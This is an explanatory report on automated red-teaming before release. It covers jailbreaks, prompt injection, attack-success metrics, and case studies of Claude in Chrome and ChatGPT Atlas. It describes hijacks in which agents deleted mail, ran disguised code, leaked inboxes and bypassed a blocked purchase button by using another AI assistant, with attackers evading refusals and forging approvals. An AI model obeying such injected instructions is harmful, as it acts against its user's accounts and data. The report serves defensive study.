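# Automated red-teaming before release: finding jailbreaks and prompt injections in beta versions of AI systems

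## How automated attack testing before a release works

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Companies that build products on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team them before release and automate much of the attacking. One program writes attacks and sends them to the unreleased product, and another checks which ones worked. The developers then repair what they can and run the attacks again. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, distinguishes red-teaming, which probes how a system behaves under hostile or unexpected input, from ordinary quality testing with "evals", which measure whether it behaves as intended.

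### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Suppose a company sets up a maths tutor for children that is allowed to give hints but not full solutions. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the whole solution aloud, and the tutor writes the play. The harm here is small, but people have tried using fiction in the same way to get help with much worse things. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a system's safeguards across many harmful requests, because someone who finds one doesn't need a new method for each request.

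Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat. For example, a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only orders, but a customer gets it to answer in verse by sending a message disguised as new instructions from the shop. Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who, without access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

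People in the field disagree about where jailbreaks end and prompt injections begin. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to people using it for jailbreaks. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into a model, whereas an injection requires an application that joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. The security foundation OWASP defines injection much more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP counts any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, so the pupil's play is an injection too. Anyone comparing published rates has to check which definition each source uses.

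Prompt injection works because a model receives everything as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a field meant for data. Programmers largely solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and have no built-in distinction between an instruction and a document. If that is right, developers can measure and reduce the rate of successful injections through testing, but they should not expect to eliminate the vulnerability.

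Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections need different tests. To test for jailbreaks, a developer sends requests that the product should refuse and checks the replies for forbidden content. To test for indirect injection, the developer gives an agent (a model that can use tools such as email or a browser) an ordinary task, plants the attack in material the agent will encounter during the task, and checks what the agent did. The agent's reply to the user may look normal even if the attack succeeded. The harmful action may look normal too, because an email agent is supposed to send email. If the only thing wrong with a message is that the user never asked for it, a filter that looks for dangerous content won't catch it.

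OWASP ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in its list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, published in August 2026. Prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP says the count is low because teams work hard to prevent injection and few clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if criminals had so far found easier ways to break in. Developers cannot use incident records to predict how well a new product will withstand attacks.

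### The stages of a release

Companies name the release stages differently. Microsoft's *Infrastructure Lifecycle FAQ* lists an invitation-only private preview, a public preview open to all customers, and general availability with full support for the Azure cloud service. AI products also have an internal build before these stages, and many companies release the finished product gradually to a growing share of users.

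| Stage | Who uses the product | What testers can see | What developers can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal build | Staff and invited specialists | Hidden instructions, logs, detector scores, versions with safeguards switched off | Everything, including the model's training |
| Private beta | A limited group of outside users | The same for staff, plus real tasks and real web pages; outside users see only the product | Nearly everything; features may change a great deal |
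| Staged rollout | A growing share of customers | Live use and user reports | Safeguards, permissions and the pace of the rollout; a retrained model has to replace one in use |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | The same for staff; outside researchers and attackers see what customers see | The same, but customers now rely on stable behaviour |

The version testers get affects what they can find. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives the example of an early model without its safeguards. Testing it can reveal new risks that come with greater ability, but reveals little about gaps in safeguards that the developer has yet to add. A private beta is better for finding those gaps because the safeguards are in place and the content is real, though the users are few and mostly friendly. Microsoft's *Operate a responsible generative AI solution* recommends starting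 with a restricted group of users to get feedback.

The general rule that software faults are cheaper to fix early is less certain than its fame suggests, though advocates of early testing usually cite it. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to resolve an issue later. They also reviewed older evidence, including reports by engineers from Toshiba and IBM that a fault found after delivery of a large project cost 137 or 117 times as much to fix as an early one, but nobody can check the data behind those ratios. At NASA, some non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. All 171 projects used the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes, so the finding may not hold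 for every team.

Finding jailbreaks and prompt injections before release matters more for limiting exposure to attacks than for saving programmers' time. An attack that works on an internal build has harmed no one. If it works on a public product, someone may already have used it to take a user's files, the method may be circulating, and the developer has to fix the product without breaking what customers depend on. Before release, the developer can also use remedies that later become awkward, such as retraining the model, removing a tool or leaving out a feature.

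### The parts of an automated suite

Published methods divide the work differently. OWASP's *AI security testing* starts with objectives and threats, moves to attack scenarios, and ends with execution and risk assessment. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) has eight phases, the last of which cover reporting and remediation. An automated suite has much the same components whichever method a team follows.

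Automated attack testing begins with scenarios, each made up of a user's task, a place where the attacker can put text, and a harmful goal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes scenarios for testing prompt injection. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings (office work, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking), each with its own tools. In every scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data that contains a malicious one. CAISI added harmful goals that the framework lacked, such as getting the agent to download and run an untrusted program, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. It also fixed bugs in the existing scenarios. Such fixes matter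 because an attack that fails because of a broken test looks the same in the results as an attack the model resisted.

A test suite also needs some scenarios with no attack in them, because a product that abandons every task will pass every attack test. Refusing or dropping legitimate work is called over-refusal, and it can make a system look safer than it is.

An attack source, which can be a stored list, a language model or a person, then supplies the hostile text. The suite sends that text to the target, the model or product under attack. The target runs inside its harness, the software that gives the model tools, permissions and instructions. Testing the model without the harness is easier but reveals less. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that a safe model can become dangerous once someone connects it to code execution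 or a payment service. They recommend testing each safeguard alone as well as the whole system, since a strong safeguard can hide a weak one, and two that catch the same attacks may be no better than one. Testing agents this way takes a lot of engineering, because the team has to build virtual machines and fake websites and mailboxes. Where these are much simpler than the real internet, Wang and colleagues want testers to report the difference.

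The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. For a prompt injection, it can often be a short program that checks whether the system sent the forbidden email. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because the judge has to read the reply and decide whether it contains real help. Most suites use a language model for this, and it makes mistakes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that the company's researchers found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of models as judges.

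People then triage the successful attacks by how much they matter. CAISI ran five malicious tasks that succeeded 57% of the time on average, but its staff found the average a poor guide to danger. Downloading and running a malicious script succeeded often and would make many further attacks possible. The most elaborate task, in which the agent sends out the user's largest files, deletes them and delivers a ransom note, succeeded much less often but would do great damage if it worked. Triage also reveals cases that no rule covers. After a campaign, OpenAI checks whether each example breaks an existing policy or shows that the company needs a new one.

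Developers can fix a weakness through adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They can also add a classifier, a separate detector that screens inputs, outputs or actions; one that reads the model's internal activity is called a probe. Or they can change the harness so that a deceived model can do less. David C emphasizes this last remedy most and cites the rule that a model handling text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. David C also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

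Finally, the team saves the successful attacks and reruns them on each new build, in case a change has reopened an old vulnerability. Engineers call this regression testing. In 2026 Microsoft released an open-source framework for it, ASSERT, which turns a written description of how a system should behave into repeatable tests.

### Three sources of attacks

Using a stored list of attacks takes the least effort. The suite replays the same attacks each time, which makes builds easy to compare, but a low score may only reflect the model's earlier exposure to similar attacks. CAISI found a large gap between known and new attacks when it tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute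 then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks written for the office setting also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the setting they target.

An attacker model is a language model that automates some of the work. It writes an attack, reads the target's response or the judge's score, and revises the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Attacks revised in response to the target's outputs or defences are called adaptive. Many attacker models spread an attack over a whole conversation. This is worth testing because Wang and colleagues report that models hardened against single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable over several turns. This type of attacker model does not change between runs, so any information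 it gathers about a target is lost when the run ends unless the suite saves it.

An attacker model can be trained with reinforcement learning. It tries an attack, the judge gives it a numerical reward, and the training process adjusts the model's internal settings to make well-rewarded attacks more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the attacker has learned what works on the target it trained against.

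Automated attack testing goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to attack another. At the time, developers still relied mostly on test questions written by hand. The paper opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after users goaded it into posting racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked that one. In the paper's method, an attacker model generates questions, the target answers them, and a classifier marks the offensive answers. The attacker was DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the target was a chatbot built on Gopher.

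Perez and colleagues first used an attacker model without any extra training, prompting it to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It generated half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing the questions by hand. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40% but made the questions repetitive. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because training had favored one successful line of questioning, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model gave more varied questions but fewer offensive replies. The 40% therefore reflects how badly the chatbot handled roughly one topic, so the 3.7% is a better guide to how widespread its faults were.

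Developers of trained attackers have struggled with this trade-off ever since. In 2024, OpenAI described one way to address it. A capable model generates many specific goals, and the company then trains an attacker, rewarding it both for achieving a given goal and for differing from attacks it has already tried.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Testers compute it either per attempt, as the share of all attempts that succeed, or per scenario, as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two methods can give very different figures.

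A developer can truthfully publish an attack success rate per attempt or per scenario, and the two can differ widely. If a test makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios with at least one success, is 10% if all ten successes were in the same scenario and 100% if each scenario had one.

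The attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets at one scenario, links the two rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success. A hundred give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and 300 give about 95%. A product that stops 99 attacks in 100 will therefore probably fail against someone who can try a hundred times without penalty. The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the product. Someone who plants text on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents, while someone typing jailbreaks into a chat may lose the account. Wang and colleagues therefore consider tests with unlimited queries unrealistic for products whose owners ban abusers.

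Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts at 57% would have raised it to almost 100%. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the same attack succeeds on the first try in some and fails in others no matter how often it is repeated. In a hypothetical test, an attack succeeds 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attack has succeeded in only about 43% of the scenarios, while the formula predicts 63%.

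A success rate measured on first attempts can understate the danger from adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure and may be far more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Even if a few dozen attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be several per cent. The only reliable way to find out what happens after 100 attempts is to make 100 attempts, with an attacker that revises its attacks if real attackers would.

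### What human red-teamers do

Manual red-teaming, in which people devise the attacks, came first and is still used. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early red-teaming. The attacks targeted models of three sizes and four types. Among models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack, but the other types showed no such trend.

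In the campaigns that OpenAI describes, staff first decide which risks to focus on and recruit testers with relevant knowledge, such as natural scientists, security specialists, or speakers of a particular language who know a region's politics. The testers receive a version of the model, an interface and instructions for recording what they find. They may shift the focus of the campaign as they learn more. Afterwards the company sorts the results and turns good examples into automated tests for later models. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards and creating new safety measurements among the purposes of outside testing.

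People also play roles in the tests and judge the answers. For an assistant built into office software, Wang and colleagues would have some testers act like ordinary employees and others like an intruder who has logged in. It often takes a chemist to judge whether an answer about chemistry would really help someone do harm, and OpenAI expects such judgements to require more knowledge as models improve.

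Human attackers are slow and expensive. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, while its central red team, which uses both people and tools, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The periods differ, and a review is smaller than an attack campaign, but most of those products very likely did not have their own team of specialists.

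People and programs also tend to try different kinds of attack. When Perez and colleagues compared their model-generated questions with questions written by paid human adversaries, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the generated ones. People tended to provoke the chatbot, while the attacker model more often found innocent-looking questions that still drew bad replies. In practice, testers combine the two approaches. CAISI's 81%, for example, came from attacks that people devised and software then ran across many tasks.

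## Claude in Chrome: from a 1,000-user pilot to general release

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic. It lets the company's AI model, Claude, see the page a user has open, click, type, fill in forms and move between sites, using any account the user is logged in to. An attacker who gets Claude to follow instructions hidden in a web page or an email can act as the user. Anthropic announced the extension on 26 August 2025 as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers and made it generally available on 26 August 2026. During that year, the company published several sets of attack success rates, and security firms published attacks of their own.

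### The pilot

According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), the company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios before the pilot, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without its new defences. In one successful attack, an email posing as one from the user's employer asked the recipient to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. While processing the inbox, Claude followed these instructions and deleted the user's emails without asking.

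Anthropic then rewrote Claude's standing instructions on sensitive data and blocked financial, adult and piracy sites. It also began testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. The attack success rate fell to 11.2%, and Claude now recognised the mailbox email as phishing. All of these tests ran in an autonomous mode, in which Claude acts without asking for approval. By default, the pilot version asked before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data, so most users had a protection that the tests left out. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts per case, but it probably made more than one, since no whole number out of 123 rounds to 11.2%.

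Anthropic also tested four types of attack that exist only in browsers, such as form fields invisible to people and instructions placed in a page's address or tab title. New defences cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic designed the defences for these four types, so the result is good evidence that they work against those attacks but weak evidence about others.

Anthropic wrote that it ran the pilot because internal tests cannot reproduce the full complexity of real browsing, including what people ask for, which sites they visit and what malicious content looks like in practice. It wanted to train both the model and the classifiers on examples of unsafe behaviour and new attacks from real use. To limit the damage during the pilot, it chose trusted testers without safety-critical systems and advised them not to use Claude on financial, legal and medical sites. These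 precautions also made the pilot a less demanding test than a public release, because criminals had little reason to write attacks for 1,000 cautious people.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Two days before the announcement, Willison had predicted that nobody could build this kind of browser extension safely. Willison praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but saw no good case for releasing such a product without completely reliable protection, and doubted that ordinary users could make good security decisions when the extension asked for approval.

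The 11.2% is the chance that an attack works once Claude encounters it, and most pages and emails contain no attack. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost, and would gain a lot if it worked on one in nine of those whose Claude reads it. Willison's objection would also still apply at a much lower rate, since he objects to the lack of full protection.

### November 2025: 100 attempts per environment

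On 24 November 2025 Anthropic expanded the pilot into a beta for everyone on its Max plan. It also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and new results from testing the extension with an automated attacker it calls "Best-of-N". Best-of-N methods make N attempts at a problem and rely on the best one being good enough. Anthropic's attacker tries and combines many injection techniques already known to work, and it gets 100 attempts at each environment, a simulated setting in which Claude carries out a task. The attacker is adaptive and can find combinations that nobody has tried, but because it starts from known techniques, it is less likely to find a completely new kind of attack.

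Anthropic ran the attacker against four models, each with no safeguards, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with improved ones.

| Model | Model alone | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the safeguards. Sonnet 4, an older model, resisted attacks better with the November safeguards than Opus 4.5 did without safeguards. The August safeguards had halved the attack success rate in the August tests, but against Best-of-N they cut it by less than a quarter for every model, and by only a twentieth for Opus 4.5. The models and test conditions differed, but one likely reason for the smaller effect is that Anthropic had built the August safeguards around the August attacks.

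The 1.4% figure is the success rate per attempt, counting only attacks that Claude encountered. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 76%, but Anthropic did not publish a rate per environment. Each result is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, equivalent to about 22 to 32 environments at 100 attempts each. A 1.4% rate therefore means about 30 to 45 successes, which could all have come from one environment or been spread across most of them.

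The company wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that human researchers still found more creative attacks than its automated systems did. Even so, it cited these improvements as part of the reason for widening the beta, which it extended to all its paid plans on 18 December.

### August 2026: a harder test

By the time of the general release, the old test was saturated. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in it succeeded against three newer models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. A saturated test can still reveal that a new build has reopened an old weakness, but it cannot show which of two models is safer or whether an extra safeguard helps, so Anthropic retired it.

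The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic described it in the system card for Opus 5, the safety report it published with that model in July 2026. The test has 129 environments, none of them used in training, and the attacker gets ten attempts at each. A program inside the environment checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Anthropic chose environments in which Claude was certain to see the attack, so that a model could not pass by failing to reach the malicious text.

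In the results published with the general release, attacks that reached the model without safeguards in place succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With probes and a classifier that checks actions, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. The rate against Fable 5 with these safeguards was 0.3%, and Anthropic's staff reviewed those successes by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

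In the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards available in November 2025 and 17.6% of the time without them. Those safeguards had stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 alone in the old test, but they stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that people wrote later. The 1.4% success rate that supported the wider beta was therefore a fair measure of resistance to Anthropic's own attacker but a poor guide to resistance against skilled people. CAISI's tests of an older Claude model had shown the same problem.

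The system card's results also show that newer models are not always more resistant. When the models reasoned at length before acting, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, which came between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, and 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5. With both of the software safeguards around the model switched on, which Anthropic calls auto mode, Opus 4.8 failed in one of 129 scenarios and Mythos 5 in none.

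Rates per attempt and per scenario differ in this test too. Opus 5 on its own failed on 3.7% of attempts. If those failures had been independent, ten attempts would have produced at least one failure in about 31% of the scenarios, but only 11 of the 129 had one, or 8.5%. The roughly 48 failures were therefore concentrated, averaging more than four in each of those 11 scenarios. Sonnet 5 had only 12 failures, spread over nine scenarios, so most of them did not repeat. Repeated failures are much more useful to developers than scattered single ones, because a scenario that fails four times in ten points to a particular weakness that someone can study and repair.

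The zero for Opus 5 also needs careful interpretation. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks users will meet, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, since they don't include the attacks of 2027. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was hopeful, but the article noted that the zero holds only with auto mode on.

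Anthropic's help page for users, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, is more cautious and states that "the risk is not zero." It gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, which matches one success in the 1,290 attempts of the new test. During the pilot, Anthropic described users' permissions as the first line of defence. According to the help page, in the version of the side panel that most subscribers now get, Claude by default approves its own actions if the classifier labels them safe. Financial sites, which the pilot version blocked, now need only the user's permission. Anthropic has therefore used better safeguards to make the product more convenient as well as safer, and a classifier failure matters more than it would have in 2025. The release post does not report how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions.

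### Why the figures do not form one trend

Claude in Chrome very probably became harder to attack over the year, but we cannot tell how much harder from the series 23.6%, 11.2%, 1.4% and 0%, because nearly everything about the measurement changed in that time.

The attacks changed most. Opus 4.5 with the November safeguards had an attack success rate of 1.4% against Best-of-N and 16.7% against the professional red-teamers' attacks. This twelvefold difference reflects the change in attacks, so the two results don't show that the model became easier to hijack.

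Anthropic also changed how it graded the attacks, because the model that graded the November results is no longer available. It moved to a more capable grading system and had people review the successful attacks. The new method produces fewer false positives (failed attacks counted as successes), so part of any fall in the attack success rate between November and August could come from more accurate grading.

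Anthropic also ran the November tests without extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before acting, but ran the later ones with it because Fable 5 can't run without it. The setting can affect results substantially. On the new test, Opus 4.8 failed on 31.5% of attempts with thinking and 17.8% without.

The success rate also depends on which attacks testers count. If a tester plants 100 attacks, the agent encounters 50 and five succeed, the rate is 5% of the attacks planted but 10% of those encountered. In November and again in 2026, Anthropic counted only the attacks that Claude encountered, but it did not say that it had done so for the August 2025 figures. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the newer models because of how it went about its tasks, yet it had the highest rate of successful attacks.

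The product under test also changed. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that the side panel now runs as a session of Cowork, the company's agent for general office tasks, and the 2026 tests used Cowork's harness. The safe comparisons are between models or safeguards within a single test, such as Opus 4.5 at 17.6% and Opus 5 at 3.8%.

### The attack library

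Anthropic keeps a growing library of prompt injections found by its automated attackers, by outside red-teamers and through monitoring of real use. Whenever a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and the safeguards around them.

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. It also trains probes to detect attacks in whatever a tool returns to Claude, such as the text of a page or an email. When a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. The action classifier compares what Claude is about to do with what the user originally asked for and blocks the action if the two don't match.

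The mailbox email from the 2025 tests shows how the layers work together. If a user asks for a summary of the inbox, a probe should flag the email as Claude opens it, and Claude should ignore the instruction to delete messages because it has trained on similar ones. If both fail and Claude starts deleting messages, the classifier should flag the deletions because the user asked only for a summary. An attacker has to get past all three layers, and wording that gets past the probe does not automatically make the classifier treat deletion as part of summarising.

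A library can only contain attacks that someone has already found, so its value depends on how quickly new ones are added and how varied they are. It also complicates testing, because professional red-teamers contribute to both the library and the test. Some techniques may therefore appear in both, even though Anthropic keeps the 129 test environments out of training. The release post does not break the library down by source, so it is unclear how much the pilot's real browsing contributed.

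### ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed

Within ten days of Anthropic opening the beta to all paid plans in December 2025, two security firms reported ways to take over the extension. More reports followed in the spring. The firms all have a commercial interest in alarming findings, but Anthropic accepted that some of the flaws were real.

Koi, which sells software for controlling browser extensions, found a flaw that it named ShadowPrompt. An attacker could take control of Claude if a user just visited a malicious page. The extension accepted instructions from any web address ending in claude.ai. One such address hosted a bot-detection component from Arkose Labs, and an outdated version of that component let other websites run code at that address. Through that code, an attacker could send Claude a prompt that appeared to come from the user. By the time Koi published, the extension had more than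 three million users.

A test suite for the model would not have found ShadowPrompt, because the hostile text appeared to be an instruction from Claude's own user, which Claude is supposed to follow. The probes screen web content, but this prompt arrived as a user message. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request would have compared them with the forged request. Catching such a flaw requires a conventional security review of who can send messages to the extension and how it verifies them.

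Anthropic confirmed ShadowPrompt within a day of Koi's report on 26 December. On 15 January 2026 it released a version of the extension that accepts instructions only from the exact address claude.ai. Anthropic closed the report but then reopened it because users with older versions were still exposed through the Arkose component. Arkose repaired the component in February. Koi praised the response.

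The January fix did not stop the next attack, which came from claude.ai itself. In April 2026 LayerX, another browser security firm, showed that any other extension in the user's browser could send instructions to Claude, even one with no special permissions. An extension can add code to the pages a user visits, including claude.ai, and Anthropic's extension trusted any code running on that page without checking its source. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* calls the flaw ClaudeBleed. LayerX used it to share a private file from Google Drive, send email as the user and copy code from a private GitHub repository. A regression test that replayed ShadowPrompt would not have caught ClaudeBleed.

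A test suite for the model would have missed the open message channel but could have found some of what LayerX did next. Claude refused certain actions at first, so LayerX changed what Claude saw on the page until a harmful action looked harmless. LayerX also forged the user's approval. Testers can build scenarios with misleading pages and check whether an approval was given for the action it permits, as long as they test the whole extension and not just the model.

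Anthropic told LayerX that it knew of the problem from an earlier report and had prepared a fix. The version it released on 6 May asked for approval in more cases, but LayerX got around this by starting Claude in the mode that acts without asking. A later update limited outside pages to a fixed set of approved tasks, according to OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar*. The security firm Manifold then found that a malicious extension could still trigger those tasks without a real click from the user, including some that read email, documents and calendars.

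The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold's attacks worked whichever Claude model the user selected, since "the bug is in the extension, not the model." Anthropic closed both of Manifold's reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered one problem. The other problem concerned a setting that, in Anthropic's view, the extension used only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. Manifold found the vulnerable code still in place on 7 July, seven weeks before general release. In September, after the release, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described another attack through malicious extensions, which affected Claude in Chrome and four other products.

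### Zenity's attack by email

The security company Zenity attacked Claude with the kind of injection that Anthropic tests for. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how the researchers sent the victim a friendly email with hidden instructions. When the victim asked Claude to summarise recent messages, Claude read the email and ran the attackers' code in the browser. Claude refused code that looked malicious, so the researchers got it to load disguised harmful code from an outside source. They copied the contents of the inbox, gave themselves access to every file in the victim's Google Drive, and took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude. Claude still delivered the summary, so the victim had no reason to suspect anything.

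The attack also worked when the user had told Claude to ask before acting. The tool that ran the code did not need separate approval, and when Claude presented a plan, it looked reasonable enough to approve. This supports Willison's doubt about relying on users' decisions.

An automated suite could well have found this one. It would have needed an email scenario, a harness that gave Claude the same code-running tool as the real product, and a judge that checked for data leaving the browser. CAISI had already used a comparable goal, getting an agent to download and run an untrusted program. Anthropic's attacker may have found something similar, since some of its attacks succeeded in November. The average success rate of 1.4% does not show how serious each success was, which could range from a stray click to the loss of every account the user has.

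Zenity reported the attack on 27 December 2025 and sent a fuller version in January. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative", and HackerOne, the platform that handles such reports, closed the second as a duplicate. Anthropic added that the second was ineligible for its disclosure programme. The company had already publicly acknowledged that some injections succeed, so it may have regarded the attack as another instance of a known weakness. When Zenity published its article in August 2026, it wrote that the vulnerabilities remained. According to Anthropic's account of its process, a successful attack belongs in the library however the company classifies the report. It is unclear from Zenity's article and the release post whether this attack was added or whether the August safeguards stop it.

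The research covered five browser agents. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some companies issued fixes, while others argued that their products were working as intended. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said of the underlying problem, "This is not a bug we can patch away." An agent that reads untrusted pages and acts across all of a user's accounts removes the separation between websites that ordinary browsers enforce.

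Zenity's attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, began with one comment planted under a post on X, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. In one demonstration, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, and the comment diverted the agent to WhatsApp, where it sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. In another, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so Atlas asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order. A test suite with a simulated shop could have tested the blocked button many times without finding this route, unless the shop also had an AI assistant. Zenity told OpenAI about the attack in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the attack depends on the product's basic function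 of reading web content and acting on it across the user's accounts.

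## ChatGPT Atlas and GPT-Red: attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In late 2025 Anthropic tested Claude in Chrome with an attacker that combined known injection techniques. Around the same time, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train an attacker to devise new ones against the agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. That attacker exposed weaknesses in a browser that people were already using. In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a much larger attacker also trained by reinforcement learning, whose attacks it had used to train its GPT-5.6 models before their release.

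### The Atlas attacker

In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker can test an injection before submitting it. While reasoning about a task, the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across that text in the middle of a job. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. The attacker may repeat this process several times before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success, so it improves over its training as well as within each attempt.

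The record is far more useful to the attacker than knowing only whether the attack succeeded. When an injection fails, the agent may have ignored the text, or it may have started to obey and then decided that the request looked suspicious. These failures call for different revisions, and the agent's reasoning shows which one happened. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders and counts its own access as an advantage over real attackers. An attack found this way would still work for anyone else who came up with it, so the access helps OpenAI find a weakness sooner but doesn't change how serious the weakness is.

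OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because harmful goals such as sending an email or moving money take an agent many steps, and whether the attack worked is clear only at the end. Most earlier automated attackers were used for simpler goals, such as getting a target to print a particular phrase or make one wrong tool call. The Atlas attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps.

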